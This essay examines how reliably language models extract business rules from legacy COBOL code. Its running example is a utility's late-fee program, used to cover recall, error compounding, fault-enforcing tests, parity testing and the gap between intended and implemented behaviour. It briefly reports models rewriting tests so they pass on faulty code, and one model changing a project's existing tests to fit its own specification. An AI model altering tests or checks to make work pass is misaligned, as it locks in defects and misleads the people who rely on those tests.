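Ahmed and Galib do report recall. Their tool found 98 of the 106 rules. Three of the eight it missed were in a program for escalating faults, where the thresholds for tracking service deadlines were inside nested conditions. With so few rules, a standard 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 86% to 96%. The real uncertainty is larger because all the rules come from eight programs by the same author.

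Of the 106 rules, 42 are implicit, so a reader has to infer them from details such as default values and error handling. These are probably the rules an institution is least likely to have written down elsewhere. Ahmed and Galib don't report recall for them separately, but it could be as low as 81% if all eight missed rules were implicit.

Recall is much worse in Swimm's results. Claude Code mentioned 69–86% of the paragraphs in the hospice program and 24–35% of those in the outpatient program. This test is generous, since Claude Code could mention a paragraph and still miss or garble its rules. But some of the paragraphs it left out may contain no business rule.

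Swimm estimates that each run on the outpatient program missed 300 to 350 rules, but doesn't explain how it got that number. The three runs produced 140, 199 and 226 rules, so recall would be between 29% and 43%. None of the runs produced a rule for the 70-line paragraph that determines whether Medicare pays a claim and caps the patient's share of the cost.

The range from 140 to 226 rules is itself a problem, because the code and instructions were the same in every run. Some of the variation may come from one run stating as two rules what another states as one. But an institution that ran the extraction only once wouldn't know whether its list was short or long compared with other runs.

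*Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) provides some independent evidence, having tested how well models answer questions about the outpatient program. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, answered 98.4% correctly when it could choose from a list of options and the input was about 32,000 tokens (word fragments). Without the options it answered 62.3% correctly, and with an input of 512,000 tokens only 32.0%. Rule extraction resembles the harder versions of this test because nobody supplies a list of possible rules and the programs are long.

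### Tests of working code

Another way to judge an extraction is to build new software from the rules and test how it behaves. Ahmed and Galib did this with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the new programs passed an average of only 23.0% of tests.

They blame the step that writes the new code rather than the extraction, and their results mostly support this. The tool extracted 13 of the 14 rules in a program for activating services, yet with GPT-4o-mini the new version failed every test whichever method they used. For a program that handles billing disputes, the pass rate fell from 75.8% to 12.1% when they added a feedback step meant to correct errors. Pass rates were also too erratic to be a good measure of the extracted rules. For the fault-escalation program without feedback, the average of 27.8% came from one trial at 83.3% and two at zero.

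The pipeline's pass rate was even lower with larger models, at 15.3% for GPT-4o and 7.8% for GPT-5.3-codex. Ahmed and Galib don't report how well either model extracted the rules.

By late 2026, models had become much better at translating COBOL programs into other languages. OpenAI announced a test of this in *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* on 19 October 2026, and Miranda (2026) reports the results in *ChatGPT ya programa en COBOL*. GPT-6.1 Sol translated programs into C++, Java, Kotlin, Python or Rust, and succeeded 86.6% of the time with little reasoning and 97.9% with more. A translation succeeds only if it passes every hidden test, with output that matches the original byte for byte. Ahmed and Galib's measure is more lenient because it counts each test passed.

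This is good evidence that a current model can work out what a COBOL program does, but only indirect evidence about rule extraction, because a model can translate a program without stating its rules. For example, it could copy the late-fee program's postcode check into Java perfectly without reporting that postcode 99999 removes a fee. The hidden tests also cover only the situations that somebody chose to test.

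Vals AI, an outside evaluator, reports lower scores for translation. In its *Code Migration* benchmark, in which models rebuild working programs in another language, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led on 29 October 2026 with 69.8%, and Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra were within about two points. Vals AI has since replaced this version with one that has revised tests, and its tasks differ from OpenAI's, so the lower scores may be due more to the tests than to the models.

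*LegacyCodeBench* tests older models on 200 real COBOL programs. Legacy Insights, a specialized tool from Hexaview, came first with 92%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 with 90% and GPT-4o with 86%. Its lead came from one of the benchmark's three component scores, where it got 96% and Claude Sonnet 4 got 78%. Claude was slightly ahead on the other two, so different weights could have reversed the order.

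None of these tests measures precision and recall for business rules extracted by a late-2026 model. The translation results suggest that current models would do better than those in the four main evaluations, but they don't show how much better.

### From correct rules to correct cases

An agent handles cases, and one case can depend on many rules. Suppose each rule is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others. A case that depends on *n* rules then has all of them right with probability *p* to the power *n*:

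| Chance that each rule is right | 3 rules | 10 rules | 30 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 80% | 48% | 11% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 97% |

If each rule has a 93% chance of being correct, the experts' figure for Kalohia's tool, fewer than half of the cases that involve ten rules would have every rule right. Getting all ten right in 95% of those cases would require each rule to be correct about 99.5% of the time.

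The table assumes that the extraction found every rule in some form. If it missed 5% of the rules and 93% of the rest were correct, the chance of getting any given rule right would be 0.95 × 0.93, or about 88%. All ten would then be right in only 29% of cases.

In practice, several errors often have the same cause, so they aren't independent. The 11 Medicare rules that lost a condition all lost the same one. If a tool misreads a field or skips a paragraph, every rule that depends on that field or paragraph can be wrong.

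The number of cases with no errors depends on how the wrong rules are distributed. If 100 cases depend on ten rules each, with no rule in common, 93% accuracy means that 70 of the 1,000 rules are wrong. Only 30 cases are entirely right if each wrong rule falls in a different case, but 93 are if the wrong rules are all concentrated in seven cases. If errors are independent, about 48 cases are entirely right on average.

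Clustered errors therefore tend to leave more cases entirely correct than the table suggests, but they affect the same kind of case every time. The lost Medicare condition would affect every claim with zero units and no others, so a spot check of ordinary claims would probably miss it.

Dependence also weakens the common safeguard of running several models and trusting what they agree on. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* describes such a system, in use at the IT company Infosys. Three models summarize the same piece of COBOL. A fourth compares Infosys's summary with each of the other two and scores each comparison from 0 to 10. The system averages the scores, counting any disagreement as zero, and deducts a further penalty only if both comparisons end in disagreement.

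Requiring two disagreements makes a false report less likely. If the judge wrongly reports a disagreement with probability α, it makes this mistake in both comparisons with probability α². With α at 10%, that is 1%. As the paper acknowledges, this calculation holds only if the mistakes are roughly independent. But the same judge makes both comparisons, and both involve the same Infosys summary, so if it misreads a passage in one comparison, it could well misread it in the other.

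Agreement between models is even less useful for finding omissions, because all of them may leave out the same thing. The Infosys system therefore uses a model to separately compare the summary with the code and rate the summary's coverage from 1 to 5.

Claude Code missed the Medicare payment paragraph three times, which suggests a weakness common to all three runs but could also be chance. If each run covered a random 30% of the paragraphs, there would be a 34% chance (0.7³) that all three missed any given paragraph. The three runs combined would then cover about two thirds of the paragraphs, up from 30% for a single run.

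### Problems with gold standards

The gold standard can contain the same mistakes as the extraction. In Ahmed and Galib's study, GPT-4o listed candidate rules from the code, and one annotator edited the list and removed about a third. That annotator had also written the programs and later decided which extracted rules matched the list. A second annotator checked the matches for three of the eight programs and agreed with them. Ahmed and Galib acknowledge that relying on a single annotator is a weakness.

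GPT-4o-mini then did the extraction, so two related models had read the same code. If both missed a default value and the annotator didn't notice, the rule would be on neither list and recall would be unaffected. An annotator who wrote the programs may remember putting the rule there, but the people who wrote real legacy code have often retired.

A standard method that ecologists use to count animals can estimate how many items two lists have both missed. It estimates the total by multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the number of items they share. Ahmed and Galib's gold standard has 106 rules, the tool extracted 115, and 98 are on both lists, so the estimated total is 124. If the tool's additional rules are real, the two lists together contain 123 different rules, and only about one would be missing from both. But the method assumes that the lists are independent. Two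 related models reading the same code are likely to miss the same rules, so the number missing from both could be much higher.

Kalohia's gold standard is better grounded, because mainframe experts wrote it and more than one person judged the results. But the experts compared the tool's output with their own analysis of the code. Nobody reading the late-fee program would list flood relief, so a tool that found LF-1, LF-2 and LF-3 would score 100% even though it missed flood relief.

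The scores also depend on what counts as one rule. LF-2 sets the fee to zero for accounts at most 30 days late and for type S accounts. Suppose a tool finds everything in the late-fee program except the type S exemption. If the gold standard lists the exemption as a separate rule, the tool has found three of four rules, and its recall is 75%. If the exemption is part of LF-2, there are only three rules, and recall is 67% if the reviewer rejects the incomplete LF-2 or 100% if the reviewer accepts it.

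Precision and recall also give every rule the same weight, however often it applies. Suppose the utility processes 100,000 accounts a month and LF-3 removes thirty fees. Missing LF-3 reduces recall from 100% to 67%, although 99.97% of accounts still get the right fee. Weighting each rule by how often it applies would better reflect the number of mistakes, but mistakes affecting bereaved customers would barely change the score. Weighting by harm would avoid that, but someone at the utility would have to decide how harmful it is to charge a bereaved customer a late fee.

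## Whether extraction finds the intended behaviour or only the implemented one

An extracted rule can match the code perfectly and still reproduce a defect. If the manual is right that the late fee starts on the 30th day, the program's "more than 30 days" is a defect, and LF-1 repeats it. Nearly all accuracy scores for extraction measure agreement with the code, so they can't reveal this kind of error.

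A fair test needs a program known to be wrong and a correct version to compare it with. Some researchers plant a fault in a working program, for instance by changing "at least 30" to "more than 30", and treat the original as the intended version. Others use real bugs that developers have fixed, and treat the fixed code as the intended version.

### Plain-English summaries of altered code

*Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to rule extraction. The researchers asked a model to explain a program in plain English, changed one detail of the code and asked again in a fresh session. A person compared the two explanations, and the model passed if the explanations revealed the change. On 150 changed versions of 50 human-written programs, GPT-4 passed 49.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 passed 85.3%.

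Another program in Khatib and colleagues' study sorts a list, and begins by checking that the list has more than one item. When they changed this to more than two, GPT-4's explanation gave the new number. When they changed it to fewer than one, the explanation still described a check for more than one, which is what a sorting program normally does. In other failures, the explanation was too vague to mention the detail that had changed.

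In a sense, GPT-4 had recovered the intended behaviour of the sorting program, but only because sorting is a textbook procedure. A model might likewise summarize the late-fee check as "30 days or more" because many companies word it that way. If the manual is right, that summary would describe the intended rule instead of what the program does, and a reviewer wouldn't learn that the two differ. For type S accounts, a model has no usual wording to draw on.

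GPT-5.2's higher score means it follows the code more closely, so it would usually reproduce a defect more faithfully too. The most useful output describes the code and also notes where it may be wrong. In another altered version, the sorting program divided the list's length by three instead of two. GPT-4 described this correctly and called it a mistake, and GPT-5.2 was better at identifying alterations as bugs. But recognizing a mistake requires information about what the code should do, and a late fee could just as reasonably start at "more than 30 days" as at "30 days or more".

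### Tests that inherit a fault

A test oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output is correct. In an automated test, it is usually an assertion, a statement such as "the fee is $30" that the output must satisfy. The finding that language models tend to base assertions on what code does, rather than what it should do, goes back to Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis's *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024). They showed four models Java code with a correct assertion and asked whether the assertion was right. They then planted a fault in the code and asked about the same assertion again.

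When the prompt included all the surrounding code, GPT-4o-mini accepted the correct assertion 60% of the time with correct code and 47% with faulty code. For DeepSeek V3, the figures were 55% and 39%. The answer should have been the same in both cases, because the intended behaviour had not changed. These models are old and were unreliable even on correct code, so the size of the drop is more informative than the scores.

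Meaningful names helped the models, since developers often give a test a name, such as "shouldThrowForExistingPath", that states what they want the program to do. When Konstantinou and colleagues replaced the names of tests and their variables with labels like "test0" and "var0", accuracy fell by up to 15.4 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and up to 6.6 points for Codestral, a model specialized in code. Some of the models' apparent grasp of intention therefore came from the names developers had chosen. The late-fee program has fairly good names, but DAYS-LATE doesn't indicate whether the 30th day counts.

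A follow-up, *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), used five newer models, most of them small. The models wrote solutions to programming tasks from written descriptions. The researchers kept only the wrong solutions, then asked the models for tests. Tests written from the description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code in the same conversation.

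Giving a model both the description and the code improved detection by an average of only 1.9 points over the code alone, and the gain wasn't statistically significant for any of the five models. Having the model summarize the code before writing the tests, which is roughly what an institution does when it extracts rules and then derives tests from them, didn't help either. Detection was still 15.5 points lower than with the description alone. On one set of tasks, even deliberately weakened descriptions led to better tests than the full description and the code together.

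For the utility, this suggests having a model write tests from the manual before it sees the program. At a detection rate of 25%, the tests would still miss many faults.

### Fault-enforcing tests

A regression test checks that a change to a program hasn't altered something that worked before. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied what happens when a model writes such tests for a faulty change. They took 145 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects. They planted faults in the functions each change affected, and kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed but some test could detect.

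For each fault, the researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the code before the change and the faulty code after it, but not the correct version, and had it write a test. They then ran the test on both the faulty and the correct code, which gives four possible outcomes.

Suppose the correct late-fee program charges from day 30 and the faulty one from day 31. For an account with a balance of $2,000, the four categories would look like this:

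| Category | On the faulty code | On the correct code | Example of a test | Share of tests, by project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | Expects a $30 fee on day 30 | 2.4–4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | Expects no fee on day 30 | 8.4–16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | Expects a $30 fee on day 45 | 41.4–69.5% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | Expects a $60 fee on day 45 | 15.9–37.0% |

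In every project, fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones, by a factor of 3.5 to 6.5.

Part of the explanation is that tools for writing regression tests normally keep a test only if it passes on the current code. A test that passes on faulty code is either weak or fault-enforcing, so this filter removes every fault-revealing test. Charoosaei and colleagues gave the model up to six turns to get each test to pass, but they also kept tests that still failed at the end. All the fault-revealing tests came from this group. The usual filter would have removed them, and 11–29% of the remaining tests would have been fault-enforcing.

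The revisions probably also favour the implemented behaviour over the intended one. If the first draft of a test expects a $30 fee on day 30, it fails on the faulty program. The easiest way for the model to make it pass is to change the expected fee to zero, after which the test passes only if the fault is present.

The filter can't be the whole explanation, though. In their 2026 experiment, Konstantinou and colleagues had the models repair only tests that wouldn't compile, and showing the models faulty code still made the tests worse.

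If an institution dropped the filter and had people review the failing tests, most of those tests would be false alarms. Only 11–14% of the tests that failed on the faulty code revealed a fault, and the rest were wrong about both versions. A reviewer would have to examine roughly seven to nine failing tests to find one real fault.

Fault-enforcing tests also tend to last. Charoosaei and colleagues followed 2,480 of them through the projects' later changes, and 83–91% still enforced their fault at the end. Nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code, and only seven began to detect the fault. The projects' own tests caught the fault at some point in 36% of cases for SciPy, but only 6% for Qiskit and 8% for pandas.

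Such a test causes the most trouble when somebody corrects the program. If the utility moves the threshold to day 30, a test that expects no fee on that day will fail, and the correction will look like a mistake. A developer then has to work out whether the program or the test is wrong, possibly years after anyone last thought about the rule.

All the faults were artificial, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real faults or current models. But the planted faults included changed comparisons and constants, so the 30-day threshold is a typical case. The existing tests had also missed these faults, as one would expect with a defect that has survived for decades in legacy code.

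### Evidence from the rest of the program

Comparing a piece of code with the code around it can help reveal whether it is wrong. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* traces this idea back more than two decades, to work by Engler and colleagues that inferred developers' beliefs from code and reported deviations as possible bugs. For example, if six of the utility's programs treat an account as overdue from day 30 and one from day 31, the program that uses day 31 is worth checking.

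Ding, Wang and Chen (2026), in *FM-AGENT*, apply a related idea to individual functions. They infer what a function should do from its callers, the parts of the program that use it. Their system, FM-Agent, begins with the functions that nothing else calls and works downwards, so it has usually examined a function's callers before it reaches the function itself. The values that a caller passes in suggest a precondition, and what the caller does with the result suggests a postcondition. If there are *n* callers, FM-Agent combines their expectations on this principle:

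```
precondition   =  P1 or P2 or ... or Pn
postcondition  =  Q1 and Q2 and ... and Qn
```

The function has to work in any situation where a caller might use it, and its result has to satisfy every caller. A language model combines these requirements in ordinary English, then reasons through the function's code in small blocks to check whether the postcondition follows. If it doesn't, FM-Agent tries up to ten times to write a test that triggers the suspected bug, and reports the bug only if an attempt succeeds.

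The main example comes from a C compiler that Anthropic built with Claude Code. One function checks whether a word is a reserved C keyword. To save time, it first rejects any word that doesn't start with one of 16 characters, but the list omits "n", so the function rejects the keyword "nullptr". A specification that Claude Code wrote from the function's own code included this restriction on first characters as if it were a requirement. The specification based on the function's callers required it to recognize the standard C keywords from the 1989 version of the language through the 2023 version. The function failed this requirement, and a four-line program containing "nullptr" confirmed the bug.

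The callers can't have supplied all of this. FM-Agent also gives the model domain knowledge, which for a compiler includes the official C standard. The knowledge that "nullptr" is a keyword most likely came from there or from the model's training. To detect wrong results, FM-Agent compares the compiler's output with the output of GCC, an established C compiler. The example shows that callers can keep a model from mistaking a faulty line for a requirement, but the correct requirement came from outside the program.

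FM-Agent found 339 new bugs in the compiler. A simplified version, which wrote specifications from the code alone, found 57, but it also skipped the block-by-block reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from taking the callers into account.

The late-fee program would be a hard case for FM-Agent because it runs on its own every night and has no callers. FM-Agent would have to rely on the program's code and whatever documents the utility supplied. Callers could help if the fee calculation were a separate routine that a second program also used. Suppose the second program prints letters on day 30 telling customers that a late fee is now on their account. Those letters would make sense only if the routine charged a fee on day 30, so FM-Agent could detect the conflict if the routine charged no fee that day.

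### Evidence from failing tests and comments

A failing test is also evidence of intended behaviour, because it records what somebody expected to happen. *Specification Vibing for Automated Program Repair* gives an example in which a model describes a buggy function in words before trying to repair it. The first description reproduces the defect, and the first repair fails its tests. A repair succeeds only after the system uses those failures to revise the description.

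In *Project Prometheus*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested how much a good specification can help with repairs. They used 680 real bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of bugs in Java projects with the developers' own fixes. A coding agent that saw the code and a failing test repaired 520 of them. For the other 160, a second model inferred the missing requirement and wrote it as a Gherkin scenario. With that scenario, the coding agent repaired 119 more, or 74% of the remaining bugs.

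This result is an upper limit. Before the coding agent saw a scenario, the system checked that the scenario failed on the buggy code and passed on the code the developers had already fixed. If the scenario didn't meet both conditions, the model wrote another. An institution has no fixed version to check against, since that is what it is trying to produce. Wang and Huang acknowledge this and say they aimed to measure the theoretical upper bound. Some of the 119 repairs may also have succeeded because the agent got a second attempt.

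They suggest three substitutes for the fixed code. Some projects already have scenarios of this kind and can use them directly, though an old COBOL system is unlikely to. Another option is to check only that the scenario fails on the existing program, but this is a weak filter. A scenario in which the late fee starts on day 10 would fail on the utility's program, and so would one in which it starts on day 30. The last option is to have a developer review the scenarios, which are usually under ten lines long. For the late fee, the scenario might read:

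```
Given an account that is exactly 30 days late
When the nightly run sets the late fee
Then the fee is 1.5% of the balance
```

A person who knows the company's policy could judge this quickly, provided that such a person exists.

In one repair, some of the project's existing tests required the buggy behaviour, so a correct fix made them fail. A stronger model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, changed those tests to match the specification. This was the right decision because the specification was correct, but if it had been wrong, the same step would have removed a valid test.

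Comments in the code can also record intentions. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, gave two language models the comments that developers had written above Java functions and asked for postconditions, which are conditions that the results should meet. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, cites their finding that these postconditions caught one in eight real bugs. In one case, a comment gave the number of characters to display per line, and GPT-4 turned this into a check that no line was longer. The check failed because a bug made some lines too long.

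The postconditions from two models and two versions of the instructions together caught 64 of 525 bugs (12.2%), and the best single combination caught 47 (9%). GPT-4 caught 47 bugs when it saw the buggy code along with the comments, and 35 when it didn't see the code. Konstantinou and colleagues found the opposite in 2026, but their task descriptions were meant to be detailed enough to write the whole program from. Comments are often incomplete, and GPT-4's conditions were less likely to compile when it hadn't seen the code. Hiding the code is therefore likely to work best when the written description is fairly complete.

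A wrong threshold is one of the harder kinds of bug to catch with checks based on documentation. *SpecProbe* reports that postconditions based on documentation revealed 42 (8.2%) of 515 bugs that developers had fixed by changing a branch or a loop. They revealed none of 39 bugs in reading and writing data, where the requirements were typically undocumented. If the late-fee program had a comment saying that the fee applies from day 30, a model could turn it into a check. But some extraction tools, such as Rajbhoj and colleagues' pipeline, delete the comments first.

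### What parity tests establish

Parity tests can't separate intended from implemented behaviour, because they pass only when the new system's output matches the old system's. Every parity test that covers a defect is therefore, in effect, a fault-enforcing test. For example, if the utility corrects the late-fee threshold during the migration, the parity test for day 30 fails.

Ahmed and Galib try to avoid this circularity by generating tests from their specification graph instead of directly from the old code. This helps if someone has corrected the graph first. Otherwise the graph contains LF-1 as the tool extracted it, and the test for day 30 still checks that no fee is charged.

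Parity tests can establish that two programs behave alike, including in rare situations. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes a thorough parity-testing method called Locksmith, developed at American Express for translating COBOL into Java. Locksmith runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and compares which paragraphs of each program ran, which outside operations each performed and in what order, and the values each ended with.

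Inputs that reach the rarely used parts of a program are hard to find. Locksmith first runs six search algorithms, which try different combinations of records, starting values and simulated responses from databases and other systems. When they stop making progress, an AI agent proposes a change to force execution into a section the search can't reach, and Locksmith makes the same change to both programs. It keeps the change only if this reaches new code and the two programs' results still match. The search then resumes from there.

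On a production-like program of 4,114 lines, all 166 tests passed by the end of the process, and they covered 91.9% of the program's branches. Before that, whenever the two programs disagreed, the agent proposed corrections to the translation tool or the simulated environment, and the comparison continued. On a public program of 924 lines, the tests covered 74% of the branches.

Ferenczi and colleagues state that "parity preserves bugs", and that verifying correctness requires a specification from outside the system. They plan to move the program first and improve it later, and they regard preserving bugs as desirable during the move because maintainers would otherwise have to investigate every difference as a possible migration error. They also describe "broken-as-usual" cases, in which a system has never met its original definition but people have come to treat its behaviour as part of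 the product. The missing fee on day 30 could easily be one of these.

Tests that cover every branch can miss an error in a threshold, even when the aim is only to check that a translation behaves like the original code. Suppose the original charges a late fee when an account is more than 30 days late. Testing one account that is 10 days late and another that is 45 days late covers both branches. But if the translation changed "more than 30" to "30 or more", both accounts would get the same result as before. Only an account exactly 30 days late would expose the difference.

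### Testing the 30-day threshold

The utility's one advantage is that its manual describes the fee independently of the code. A model that had seen only the manual could write a test for a $30 fee on a $2,000 balance exactly 30 days late. The test would fail on the existing program, revealing the disagreement between the manual and the code.

The same procedure would also produce test failures that look like bugs but may not be. The manual doesn't mention postcode 99999, so a test based on the manual would expect customers with that postcode to pay the fee. An engineer who treated every failure as a defect would correct the day-30 threshold but also remove the only mechanism that exempts bereaved customers from the fee.

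The test for day 30 doesn't show whether the program or the manual is wrong, either. Charoosaei and colleagues could label each test because they had planted the faults and knew which version was correct. The utility knows only that its program and manual conflict. On the existing program, a test that expects a fee on day 30 fails and one that expects no fee passes, whichever record is right. If the manual is right, the first test reveals a fault and the second enforces it. If the company deliberately allowed an extra day and never updated the manual, the first test is mistaken and the second protects the correct behaviour.

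## Whether code alone can settle what was intended

The utility could read every line of its late-fee program, watch it run for a year and still not know whether starting the fee on day 31 is a mistake. A short argument explains why, and it applies to any program:

1. A program's code and the records of its runs establish only its implemented behaviour.
2. Any implemented behaviour fits several pairs, each made up of an intention and a set of mistakes.
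3. Nothing in the behaviour shows which pair is the right one.
4. Finding the intention therefore takes evidence from outside the behaviour.

Step 2 is the easiest to prove. Choose any intention at all, list every case in which the program departs from it, and call that list the mistakes. If B is the program's behaviour and I is the chosen intention:

```
mistakes(I) = every case x where B(x) differs from I(x), with the result B(x)
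I, corrected by mistakes(I)  =  B        for every I
```

Even "charge everybody $500 on Tuesdays" fits the late-fee program, given a long enough list of mistakes. Here are three less silly pairs, with the fee each one intends on a balance of $2,000:

| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Exactly what the program does | A fee from day 30, except for type S and customers marked 99999 | A fee from day 30 for everybody |
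| Mistakes | None | The threshold | The threshold, the type S exemption and the postcode check |
| 30 days late | $0 | $30 | $30 |
| 45 days late, type S | $0 | $0 | $30 |
| 45 days late, postcode 99999 | $0 | $0 | $30 |

The program charges nothing in all three cases, whichever pair is right. Each of the three details in doubt is either intended or a mistake, so there are eight possible pairs. With twenty such details, there would be more than a million. These totals leave out mistakes of omission, such as a flood-relief rule that the company wanted but nobody programmed, and one could imagine any number of those.

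Most people would reject the Tuesday intention at once and prefer pair B to pair C. They may well be right, but they would be relying on knowledge of utilities, bereavement and the mistakes programmers make, none of which is in the program's behaviour.

### Simplicity and the separation of wants from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a parallel result about people. Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out what somebody wants by observing what they do. People make systematic errors, so the observer has to infer the wants and the errors together. The paper represents a person's behaviour as a policy π, their wants as a reward function R, and whatever turns wants into actions, biases included, as a planner p:

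```
p(R) = π
```

For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p produces π when given R, because a planner can ignore R and always produce π. Watching for longer doesn't help, since the result holds even if the observer knows the policy perfectly. In the utility's case, R would be what the company wanted, p the process that turned those wishes into code, and π the program's behaviour.

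When several explanations fit the same data, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. By this measure, three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be:

- The person wants nothing in particular and would behave this way whatever they wanted.
- The person wants exactly what they do and never makes a mistake.
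- The person wants the opposite of what they do and gets it wrong every time.

Any pair of wants and planner must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy. Each of these three pairs adds only a few instructions to that minimum. Reversing both the wants and the planner in any sensible pair gives another pair that produces the same behaviour and is about equally simple.

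The claim that a *sensible* pair is more complex than the absurd ones is less secure, because Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture, arguing from the number and detail of human biases. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give the sensible pair a very short code.

Pair A describes someone who wants exactly what they do and never errs. Companies assume pair A whenever they use old code as the specification for its replacement. A preference for simpler explanations gives them no reason to stop, because pair B has to account for the same behaviour and also describe a mistake.

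According to Armstrong and Mindermann, telling the pairs apart requires "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation can't supply these. People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. An engineer who sees "more than 30" in the program and "from the 30th day" in the manual will probably suspect a programming mistake, because they assume programmers confuse the two more often than companies grant an undocumented day's grace.

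### When a machine malfunctions

The philosopher Saul Kripke made a related point about machines in a 1982 footnote and in lectures two years later. He was arguing against functionalism, a theory that compares mental states to the states of a computer program. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs the argument from a transcript. A machine that seems to multiply might instead perform "nultiplication", which gives the ordinary product for numbers below some enormous N and zero otherwise. If the machine returns zero for a very large number, it could be a broken multiplier or a working nultiplier.

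Whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on which program it is supposed to be running. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, gives the example of a stuck gear, which could be what an eccentric program requires. Asking what the machine would have done if nothing had gone wrong doesn't help, because the answer also depends on the program. One can ask the programmer which program was intended, but the answer is evidence from outside the machine.

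Several readers of Feser's post replied that an engineer could inspect the circuits. A version of this reply works for the late-fee program, because its source code settles what the computer should do with an account that is 30 days late. If the computer charged a fee that day, it would be malfunctioning.

But that only moves the question up a level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes computing systems as layers, each setting the standard for the one below. A program sets the standard for the machine that runs it, a specification for the program, and somebody's intention for the specification. So we can use line 2 to tell whether the computer has gone wrong, but not whether line 2 itself is wrong.

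The encyclopedia also reports Raymond Turner's account of what makes a description a specification. When a description doesn't match the system, one corrects the system if the description is a specification, and the description if it is a model. The same wording can be either, depending on whether somebody has given it "correctness jurisdiction". The extracted rule LF-1 starts out as a model of the late-fee program and becomes a specification, with the same wording, once a manager approves it.

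Formal proof doesn't remove the need for this step. *Computational Intention* discusses a program that could be proved to agree with a logical definition. The proof would show that the two agree, but someone would still have to treat the definition as the authority over the program, which is an intentional act.

### Names, comments, history and tests

The best objection to step 1 is that source code contains more than instructions. It also has variable names, sometimes comments, and perhaps a change history and a set of tests. The program would run the same without them, but they can record what people were trying to do.

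*Agentic AI for Software* (Roychoudhury, 2025) treats this kind of intent inference as central to trustworthy coding agents. The AutoCodeRover agent starts from a written report of a problem, looks up the parts of the program the report mentions, and works outwards from them to establish what the code should do. A successor, SpecRover, writes down the intended behaviour of each suspect function. But both agents start from a person's statement that something needs to change, and nobody has filed one about the late fee.

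The objection is correct as far as it goes, and it narrows the conclusion to behaviour. What code does can't by itself settle what was intended, but a source file may also contain notes from the people who wrote or changed it. A change record that gave the reason for the postcode check would settle its purpose, and one with only a date and initials would at least suggest whom to ask.

How much this recovers depends on what people wrote down. In the fault experiments, checks derived from developers' comments caught about one real bug in eight. Tests are also an incomplete record. Roychoudhury warns that automatic repairs fitted to one set of tests mostly fail on other tests, unless the repair tool generalizes from that set to the intended behaviour.

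Even a clear, current sentence can fit two intentions. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result could be 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that appeared more than once. He concludes that only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that makes asking the user more efficient. It generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their results differ, and asks the user whether a particular result is right. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The same approach suits the late-fee program, where three questions would separate all eight pairs: should a fee apply on day 30, to a late type S account, and to a late account with postcode 99999? A billing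 manager could probably answer the first and a clerk the third. Nobody at the company can say why type S is exempt, so someone would have to decide the answer to the second rather than remember it.

### The odd one out

Another objection is to step 3. In 2001, Engler and colleagues introduced a method that looks for code that breaks a pattern. It would flag the late-fee program if that program used day 31 while six others used day 30.

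Agreement among programs can be strong evidence of what was intended. Suppose all seven programs were meant to use the same threshold, and each programmer independently had a 90% chance of getting it right and otherwise used the other day. A six-to-one split would then favour day 30 by 9⁵, or about 59,000 to 1.

Those odds depend on assumptions that the seven programs can't confirm. If five of the six matching programs were copied from the sixth, there are only two independent programs, one for each day, and the odds fall to even. If the late fee was meant to start a day after an account becomes overdue, the late-fee program isn't an exception. If programmers got thresholds wrong 90% of the time, the same seven programs would favour day 31 by 59,000 to 1. That last assumption is ridiculous, but as with Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror-image pairs, we know that from general experience of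 programmers rather than from the code.

Comparison also works best on things a system does repeatedly, such as checking dates. The type S exemption and the postcode check may each occur only once, which would leave nothing to compare them with. A deliberate exception looks just as odd as an accidental one.

### Simple purposes

Assuming that institutions usually have fairly simple purposes, even though the mathematics allows others, rules out the Tuesday intention and millions like it. Which of the plausible pairs this assumption favors depends on what has to be simple.

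If we measure the simplicity of the whole pair, intention and mistakes together, pair A does at least as well as the others, and the program has no defects. If we measure the intention alone, pair C beats both A and B because it has no exemptions, which makes a bereaved customer's fee waiver a bug. The rule "Nobody pays a late fee" is simpler still. Neither measure favors pair B, which is probably closest to what the company wants.

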